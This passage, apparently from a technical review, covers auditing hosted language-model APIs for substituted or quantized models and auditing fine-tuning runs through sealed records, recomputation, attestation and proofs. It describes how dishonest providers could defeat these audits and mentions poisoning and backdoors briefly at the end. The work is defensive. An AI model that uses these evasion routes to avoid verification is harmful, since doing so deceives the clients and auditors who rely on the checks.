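| Package version | 2 of 4 |
| Stratification | 0 of 6 |
| Number of folds | 0 of 5 |
| **Total** | **2 of 23 (8.7%)** |

The 95% interval for the total runs from about 2% to 27%, and the projects were not a random sample. Both detections came from checks of only whether the program finishes without an error. The newer package probably broke something, but these checks would have missed a version that ran normally and gave different numbers.

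A missed change does not mean a project's results are wrong. Eleven of the 23 checks were documented examples, which developers often write to show how to use the software rather than to verify its output. Developers might also have good reason to let a test pass with a new seed, since a sound finding shouldn't depend on the seed. But an auditor can't treat a passing test as evidence that the seed, the data split or the number of folds matches what was declared. Shulepov suggests checking such choices explicitly, for example by testing class proportions after the split.

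### Comparing a hosted model with a reference copy

When a stage calls a model through a provider's interface, the auditor can vary only the questions and, with some providers, a few settings, but not the weights, their precision or the provider's system prompt. But if the developer has published the weights, the auditor can run a reference copy and compare its answers with the provider's.

An auditor comparing a provider's model with a local copy has to compare the distributions of many answers rather than look for identical ones. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) set several providers' models to always choose the most likely next word, which should remove the randomness. Across 100 questions, the answers never exactly matched those of a local copy, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

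Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced an early test of this kind. It measures how often two answers to the same question have the same token (a word or part of a word) in the same position. It makes this comparison within the reference answers, within the provider's answers, and between the two groups. The statistic is

agreement within the reference + agreement within the provider − 2 × agreement between them.

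Suppose every answer is either "yes" or "no", and the reference copy answers "yes" 80% of the time while the provider's model does so 60% of the time. Two reference answers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two provider answers with probability 0.52, and a reference answer and a provider answer with probability 0.56. The statistic is the sum of the first two probabilities minus twice the third, or 0.68 + 0.52 − 1.12 = 0.08. It would be zero if the distributions were the same. Real samples also vary by chance, so the auditor compares the result with values obtained from two sets of reference answers.

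With 25 questions and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference when one exists. In summer 2024, the test flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints (each one provider's service for one model) for Meta's Llama models. A flag did not identify the cause, which could have been quantization, a software error or a different sampling setting.

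*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer from the provider for each question. The auditor generates about 100 answers with a local reference copy of the model, then ranks these and the provider's answer by how unexpected their words are to that copy. If the provider runs the same model with the same settings, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. If its answers to many questions cluster at one end, the model or its settings differ. In experiments with quantized models, fine-tuned models, hidden system prompts and complete replacements, the method had more statistical power than the test by Gao and colleagues for the same number of requests.

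### How a provider can defeat the tests

A provider can save money by substituting a cheaper model for only some requests. The test by Gao and colleagues lost nearly all its statistical power when Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a quantized model into those of the original. When 20% of the answers came from the quantized model, the test flagged the provider about as often as it would flag an honest one.

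A provider could also recognise audit questions and send only those to the genuine model. This defeats tests that use well-known benchmarks or ask the model what it is. Zhu and colleagues use ordinary user questions, asked once each, to make an audit harder to spot.

Even if the provider doesn't recognise a benchmark, the score may not reveal that a model has been quantized. Cai and colleagues found that the full-precision version of Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test and a quantized version scored 77.8%. A provider that does not disclose its temperature, the setting that controls how often a model chooses less likely words, can also blame a lower score on a high temperature.

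Log probabilities, the model's estimates of how likely each token was, reveal much more than the text alone, but a provider can withhold them. In March 2025, four of the eleven providers that Cai and colleagues reviewed did not offer them.

### Allowing for honest differences

Honest providers also run the same model with different temperatures, default system prompts or penalties for repeated words, often without documenting them. A test that assumes one set of settings may wrongly flag these providers for substituting another model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish these differences in settings from substitution.

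Their four-step method relies on a difference in how the answers change. A changed setting tends to shift all the answers together, while partial substitution adds a few that the advertised model would be unlikely to write.

1. The auditor collects one answer to each of, say, 200 questions.
2. They run the reference copy over each answer to find the surprisal of every token, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. Each answer's score z is its total surprisal minus the expected total, divided by the standard deviation.
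3. They find the temperature at which the 200 scores add up as nearly as possible to zero. This absorbs most of the shift that affects all the answers.
4. They count the answers that still score above 3. If there are more than the limit, they flag the provider.

For example, suppose an answer has ten tokens, each with an expected surprisal of 1 and a variance of 1. The expected total is 10 and the standard deviation is √10, or about 3.2. If the actual total is 21, z is 11/√10, or about 3.5, and the answer counts as atypical.

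To set the limit, Mei and colleagues ran the reference copy under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each one, they found the number of atypical answers that 95% of simulated honest audits would not exceed, and they used the highest of these numbers. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was 7 out of 200. If a provider substitutes another model for 10% of requests, about 20 of the 200 answers come from the substitute, and the audit flags this only if at least eight answers are atypical.

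The table shows how often the audit detected substitutes for Qwen3.8-27B. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and long ones at most 400.

| Substitute | Answers | 5% substituted, 200 requests | 10%, 200 requests | 10%, 400 requests | 25%, 200 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | Short | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | Short | 29% | 83% | 98% | 100% |
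| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release | Short | 9% | 33% | 62% | 73% |
| The same, from the same provider | Long | 19% | 69% | 93% | 98% |
| The same, from the developer's platform | Long | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |

Models from other developers are easy to detect, and the previous release of the same model is the hardest. The last two rows also show that how a company runs a substitute can matter as much as which model it is. The researchers simulated these audits by mixing real answers from the substitutes with locally generated answers, so the table doesn't cover a provider trying to avoid detection.

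Mei and colleagues also adapted the two earlier tests, setting their limits to allow for the same range of honest configurations. Neither detected 10% substitution with 200 requests. The adapted version of Gao and colleagues' test used only two answers per question, but a separate check with ten per question also detected nothing, even at 25% substitution. The earlier tests were designed for known settings, and their loss of power suggests they depended heavily on that assumption. Mei and colleagues developed the competing method and wrote the adaptations themselves, so the comparison is not independent.

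Mei and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of at most 6.9% on 26 ordinary endpoints. They treated these endpoints as honest based on the providers' documentation and a short test of the temperature setting. If one of them was quietly substituting a similar model, a low alarm rate for that endpoint would reflect missed detections.

The list of legitimate configurations strongly affects the verdict. An earlier study by the same team found that the Qwen developer's own endpoint applies a penalty of about 1.5 to words that have already appeared. Audits using short answers flagged this endpoint 26.9% of the time when the researchers left penalties out of the list, and 3.5% of the time when they included them. An auditor looking for undeclared penalties would prefer the first test, because the second is designed to ignore them.

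An endpoint can be flagged for adding a system prompt, just as it can for substituting a model. One endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt was flagged in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. The test detected a real difference but could not distinguish an added prompt from a different model. However, endpoints that used 4-bit weights, a strong form of quantization, nearly always passed the audits with short answers.

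Each audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in provider charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. Auditors can therefore afford to repeat it, but they must account for false alarms, which accumulate over many audits.

### Models without published weights

Without published weights, an auditor has no reference copy and can only compare a model with its own earlier behaviour. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats this as a separate problem, in which the auditor collects answers at two times and decides whether the model has changed. Quantization, further training or a new system prompt, for example, may cause a change.

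*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) presents a more sensitive method that works when a provider releases log probabilities, and can detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning. The paper mentions three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the Grok chatbot with a modified system prompt. Monitoring could reveal such a change, but not whether the provider was serving the advertised model when monitoring began.

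All these tests need many answers, partly because the auditor cannot hold the provider's randomness fixed in the way CascadeLedger holds a router's fixed. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes tests that compare distributions from checks that use a shared sampling seed. If the provider discloses the seed and the auditor has the weights, the auditor can repeat the provider's random choices and check individual answers, allowing for small numerical differences.

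Cai and colleagues suggest trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that can produce a signed statement of the code and weights they are running. In their test with a small Llama model, this reduced tokens per second by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one. The provider must install the system and publish enough about its software for others to verify the statement, and the auditor must trust the hardware manufacturer.

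## Auditing training runs by sealed records and recomputation

Many companies fine-tune models for clients, which means training an existing model further on the client's data. The client receives a file of weights and perhaps a chart of the model's loss (a measure of its error) falling as training went on. The black-box tests described above compare a served model with a reference copy, but no such copy exists of a model that a provider has just made. The provider may have:

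- skipped some training steps to save computing time;
- changed the learning rate, the setting that controls how far each step moves the weights;
- started from a cheaper base model than the client paid for;
- trained on data that the client never declared.

The weights don't reliably reveal any of this, and the provider could have made up the chart. Repeating the whole run would expose these departures but would take about as much computation as the training did. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check a run by repeating only part of it.

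### Proof-of-Learning and its weaknesses

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that whoever trains a model should keep enough records for someone else to repeat parts of the run. This is meant to let the owner of a stolen model prove they trained it, and let a client check outsourced training. The trainer saves the weights every k steps and, for every step, records the settings, which data points were used, and a signature of those data.

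A verifier loads one saved set of weights, W(t), carries out the next k steps and compares the result, W′(t+k), with the next saved set. The verifier accepts if

distance between W′(t+k) and W(t+k) ≤ δ.

The tolerance δ allows for the rounding differences described earlier. To save time, the verifier checks only the largest updates in each pass through the data, on the assumption that forged records would contain unusually large jumps.

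The tolerance and the predictable choice of updates both turned out to be weaknesses. Fang, Jia and colleagues, a team that included all seven of the original authors, showed this in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022). They produced false proofs for two image classifiers using a small fraction of the computation needed for training. Some proofs exploited the tolerance and passed even when the verifier checked every update. Others relied on knowing which updates the verifier would choose. A stricter tolerance would risk rejecting honest trainers, and the team concluded that nobody could set the tolerance optimally without a better theory of how rounding noise affects training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed robustness to false proofs as a task for future research.

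An auditor who can recompute a training run exactly does not need to set a tolerance for differences between the results. In 2024, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* reported training runs that matched exactly across three types of NVIDIA GPU, for models of up to 117 million parameters.

### How ReplayAudit works

*REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) combines exact recomputation with random checks that the provider can't predict. It audits LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tuning, a common method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the base model's weights unchanged. An audit has five stages.

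1. Before training, the client and provider fix the specification. It names the base model and its version, and includes a digest of the base weights, the LoRA settings and other settings such as the learning rate. The client also computes a Merkle root of the dataset, a single digest that covers every item and lets someone prove later that a given item belongs to the set. They also agree on the rule for choosing which steps to check.
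2. During training, the provider commits to a record of each step. The record contains a fingerprint of the specification, digests of the training state before and after the step, and a digest of the batch of data. It also gives the loss, the size of the weight update and the learning rate. The commitments form a hash chain. Every few steps, the provider saves a full checkpoint.
3. When training ends, the provider seals the run by giving the auditor the last digest in the chain, a digest that covers all the commitments, and a digest of the final weights.
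4. After the auditor acknowledges the seal, a random draw determines which steps to check. A provider who knew the draw in advance could do only those steps honestly.
5. For each chosen step, the provider hands over the nearest earlier checkpoint, the batches and the records. The auditor restores the checkpoint, repeats the training up to the chosen step, and compares every state and reported value with the sealed records. Any mismatch or missing file leads to rejection.

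In the full design, the random draw comes from a public service that releases new random numbers on a schedule. The prototype generated its own random numbers after the seal, so an outsider would have less assurance that nobody influenced them.

As with the agent logs described earlier, the seal doesn't make the provider's records true. The evidence comes from repeating the work, and for that a checkpoint must hold everything that affects the next step:

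- the LoRA weights;
- the optimizer's two running averages, one of past gradients and one of their squares, and its step counters;
- the position in the learning-rate schedule;
- the state of the random number generators;
- the position in the dataset.

To recompute a training step, an auditor needs the optimizer's running averages as well as the weights, because the optimizer uses those averages to compute each update. An auditor who restored the right weights with the wrong averages would get a different next step and reject an honest provider.

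### What the records must tie together

The auditor can detect a swapped base model using the specification's fingerprint. If the provider trains a cheaper model and records its true fingerprint, it won't match the agreed one. If the provider records the agreed fingerprint instead, the auditor will get a different result when repeating the step with the agreed base model. The auditor can also use the batch entry to detect data from outside the declared dataset, because the provider cannot prove that such a batch belongs to the Merkle root.

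Xia and colleagues removed these entries one at a time in a separate checker and confirmed that they were needed. Without the fingerprint, the checker missed a swapped base model. Without the batch entry, it accepted undeclared batches, and without the checkpoint's digest, it accepted a forged checkpoint in the last block of steps. These results do not come from the prototype's audit of a real language model. The prototype checks each batch's digest and position but does not yet prove that the batch belongs to the declared dataset.

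### The chance of finding a bad step

If k of a run's N steps are bad and the auditor picks s steps at random, the chance of picking at least one bad step is

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. Suppose a run has 200 steps, of which 5 are bad, and the auditor picks 10. The first pick misses the bad steps with probability 195/200, the second with probability 194/199, and so on down to 186/191. The product of these ten fractions is 0.772, so the chance of picking a bad step is 22.8%.

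| Bad steps out of 200 | Chance that 10 picks include one | Picks needed for a 90% chance | Penalty needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 180 | 19 |
| 5 | 22.8% | 74 | 3.38 |
| 10 | 40.9% | 41 | 1.45 |

The last column assumes that a provider cheats whenever cheating is profitable on average. If the chance of getting caught is P, cheating stops being profitable when the penalty exceeds (1 − P)/P times what the provider saves by cheating. If P is 5%, the penalty must be more than 19 times that saving, and the client must be able to collect it.

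The chance of detection is somewhat higher because the auditor also repeats the steps between the checkpoint and the chosen step. With a checkpoint every five steps, checking step 55 means repeating steps 51 to 55. If the chosen step comes directly after a checkpoint, the auditor also repeats the previous block to verify the loss before that step. The auditor would therefore detect a single bad step at position 51 by choosing any step from 51 to 56, which raises the chance from 5% to about 27%. The auditor would detect a bad step at position 55 only by choosing step 55 or 56, so the chance is about 10%.

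### Choosing steps by their reported values

Xia and colleagues try to improve on purely random picks by favoring unusual steps. They score each step by how far its loss change and update size are from the run's medians, relative to the typical spread of each. About 80% of the picks come from the highest-scoring 15% of steps, and the rest come from all steps not yet chosen.

In three 200-step runs with a 7-billion-parameter (7B) model, they multiplied the learning rate by four at five steps. Three of the five were among the 30 highest-scoring steps each time. With ten picks, eight come from those 30, and the chance that all ten miss is

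(22 × 21 × 20)/(30 × 29 × 28) × (187 × 186)/(192 × 191) = 0.379 × 0.948 = 0.36.

The chance of picking a bad step is therefore 64%, compared with 22.8% for random picks. When five updates were skipped instead, the top 30 contained none of them in two runs and one in the third. If it contains none, eight of the ten picks are wasted and the chance of picking a bad step falls to 5.2%.

The provider also writes the values that determine the scores. In another test, Xia and colleagues replaced the values at the bad steps with ordinary-looking ones, and none of those steps remained in the top group. An auditor using the scores would then need 92 picks for a 90% chance of picking a bad step, compared with 74 when choosing at random. Repeating a bad step would still expose it, but a provider who expects auditors to use the scores can make them worse than random selection.

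### The 7B audit and its costs

To test a complete audit, Xia and colleagues fine-tuned a 7B Qwen model for 100 steps and planted three faults: a false loss at step 19, a false update size at step 35 and a skipped update at step 51. The draw selected ten steps to check, including 35 and 51. The first seven passed. At step 35, the recorded update size was zero but the recomputed size was about 0.085, so the auditor's program rejected the run and stopped. Separate checks of steps 19 and 51 caught the other two faults, and a step without a planted fault passed.

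By the time it stopped, the program had repeated 34 steps, some of them more than once, to check eight of the ten chosen steps. This took 145 seconds including loading, or 40% of the 363 seconds spent on training. The test shows that the system works from start to finish, but it used only one random draw, so it doesn't show how often the system would catch a cheating provider.

To measure whether the scores save time, they used a smaller 1.5B model and 100-step runs. For each kind of fault, they calculated how many steps they would have to pick for at least a 90% chance of including a bad one, then timed full audits with that many picks on one honest run.

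| Fault | Bad steps in the top 15% | Picks: random / scored | Median audit time: random / scored | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate × 4 at 5 steps | 2 of 5 | 37 / 12 | 265 s / 135 s | −49% |
| Learning rate × 4 at 10 steps | 5 of 10 | 20 / 6 | 189 s / 63 s | −67% |
| 5 skipped updates | 0 of 5 | 37 / 46 | 265 s / 365 s | +38% |

These savings depend on information a real auditor would not have. Xia and colleagues set the number of picks knowing how many steps were bad and how many of those were in the top group. An auditor who made 12 picks because they expected an altered learning rate would have much less than a 90% chance of picking a skipped update.

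The random audits are also a weak baseline on such a short run. Auditing all 100 steps took 766 seconds because the program checked each step separately and so repeated 395 steps in total. At that rate, going through the run once from start to finish would check every step in roughly 190 seconds, less than the 265 seconds for 37 random picks. Sampling should have a clearer advantage on long runs in which the bad steps are a fixed share of the total, because the number of picks needed then hardly grows with run length.

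Exact recomputation also slows the provider's training. For a 7B model, recording and deterministic arithmetic made training 13.4% slower with text sequences of 512 tokens, 25.9% slower with 1,024 and 49.9% slower with 2,048. Nearly all of the slowdown came from the deterministic arithmetic, while computing and storing digests added less than 1%. All 2,100 steps that the researchers repeated on models from 7B to 14B matched exactly. The auditor needs the same type of GPU and the same software, as well as access to the training data and checkpoints, which some clients and providers would not allow.

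### Trusting a platform, a chip or a proof

A client can avoid recomputation by trusting whoever runs the training platform. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that trains the model and writes its bill of materials, a list of the datasets, settings, software and outputs. Users upload their files and settings but cannot run their own code, which might falsify the record. The platform runs a fixed training program in a container, computes digests of all inputs and outputs, and signs the bill of materials. Anyone can later check whether a dataset or model has changed.

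This covers the whole run, but a dishonest or compromised operator could sign a false list. The design therefore makes sense only if the operator is independent of the company selling the model. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back the platform. The prototype also supports only classification and regression with TensorFlow, so it could not run the LoRA fine-tuning that ReplayAudit checks.

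Hardware attestation moves the trust from the operator to the chip's manufacturer. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, applies it to a public agency that uses a language model to score grant proposals. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, and the processor signs a digest of the software and configuration at launch. An auditor checks three things:

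- the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer;
- the digest matches an approved version;
- the statement contains a fresh number that the auditor supplied, so it isn't a copy of an old one.

A second signed record links the proposal, the model, the scoring rules and the score. An applicant who appeals can then learn whether the agency used the declared model on the unaltered proposal, without seeing the model or the detailed rules. Bicakci stresses that this doesn't make the score fair or correct.

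The grant design attests a scoring run but not a training run, so it identifies the model but not how it was trained. Vandendriessche and colleagues describe systems that apply similar hardware to training. One such system, AICert, ties the training configuration, dataset digests and final weights together in a single proof. Vandendriessche and colleagues object that these systems need special hardware, and that researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from the protected environments it provides.

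Attestation can also miss a hidden parameter. If the evaluation stage described earlier ran in a protected environment and read AVERAGING after launch, the launch digest would be the same whether the value was "micro" or "macro". The attested program would have to record the value.

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that lets someone confirm a computation was correct without repeating it, seeing its private inputs, or trusting an operator or a chip. Xia and colleagues cite two systems that construct such proofs for LoRA fine-tuning, VFT by Akgul and colleagues (2025) and VeriLoRA by Liao and colleagues (2026). According to Xia and colleagues, VeriLoRA takes 122 to 249 seconds per training step. A step in their own 7B runs took about 3.5 seconds, though on different hardware.

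A proof covers only the computation encoded in it. According to Xia and colleagues, a private version of their audit would have to prove the full calculation of each update (including the optimizer and its schedule), its link to the sealed records, and the membership of every batch in the declared dataset. A proof that omitted batch membership could be mathematically valid and still allow undeclared data.

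| Approach | What the client must trust | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| ReplayAudit | That the provider could not predict or influence the draw | The repeated steps match the sealed records |
| AIBoMGen | The platform's operator and its security | The files match those the platform recorded |
| Hardware attestation | The chip's manufacturer and the list of approved software | Approved software started in a genuine protected environment and signed the output |
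| Zero-knowledge proof | The proof system and the encoding of the training step | The encoded computation was correct |

### OPEN-1B

Gensyn, which runs a market for computing power, has trained a model from scratch so that anyone can repeat any training step. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) present it as the first fully auditable open-source language model. Gensyn trained the 1.6-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens with 48 H100 GPUs. The company has published the data, the training code, a digest for every step and a checkpoint for every 100 steps.

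ReplayAudit's prototype needs matching hardware, but OPEN-1B's results are meant to be identical on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple computers and ordinary processors. The main difficulty is rounding. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Gensyn's *Verde* introduces RepOps, a software library that avoids such differences by adding numbers in the same order on every machine and using one rounding convention when it multiplies and adds. It also treats extremely small numbers as zero everywhere, because Apple's GPUs do so, and computes each random number directly from the seed and a position.

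To audit a step, one machine does the work of all 48 GPUs in turn. It processes the same batches, combines the results in the order the cluster used, updates the weights and compares the digest with the published one. Gensyn restarted the run several times from earlier checkpoints, so it could also check whether the repeated steps produced the same digests.

Donaghy and colleagues say reproducible training takes about five times as long as ordinary optimized training. That figure excludes the digests, which took about six seconds per step. With them, the cluster processed 169,400 tokens per second, compared with 1,136,000 for the ordinary software, which was 6.7 times as fast. Partly because of this slowdown, OPEN-1B was trained on a tenth as much data as OLMo 2 1B, a similar open model, and it scored lower on a standard set of benchmarks, averaging 25.4 against 31.9.

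At the speed Gensyn measured, one H100 would need about 2.4 years to repeat all 80,957 steps of the run. Gensyn therefore hopes that many people will each check a part. 810 people with one H100 each could cover the run in little more than a day if each person repeated the steps between a different pair of neighbouring checkpoints. Donaghy and colleagues do not report how many steps outsiders have checked.

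If auditors check 1,000 steps at random, they have only a 1.2% chance of including one particular bad step. Donaghy and colleagues note that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. Their statement that a single final digest proves the model was trained exactly as declared is therefore true only once someone has checked every step.

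The audit also relies on RepOps, which Donaghy and colleagues describe as proprietary. An error or deliberate change in RepOps would affect training and the audit in the same way, so the digests would still match. Auditing with an independently written version of the library would be a stronger check.

None of these methods, including OPEN-1B, tests whether the declared data are harmless. In one of their simulations, Xia and colleagues included poisoned data that the provider had properly declared, and by design no audit rejected it. An image generator trained on LAION-5B exactly as its developers declared could also have passed every audit described here, despite the abuse material in its training data.
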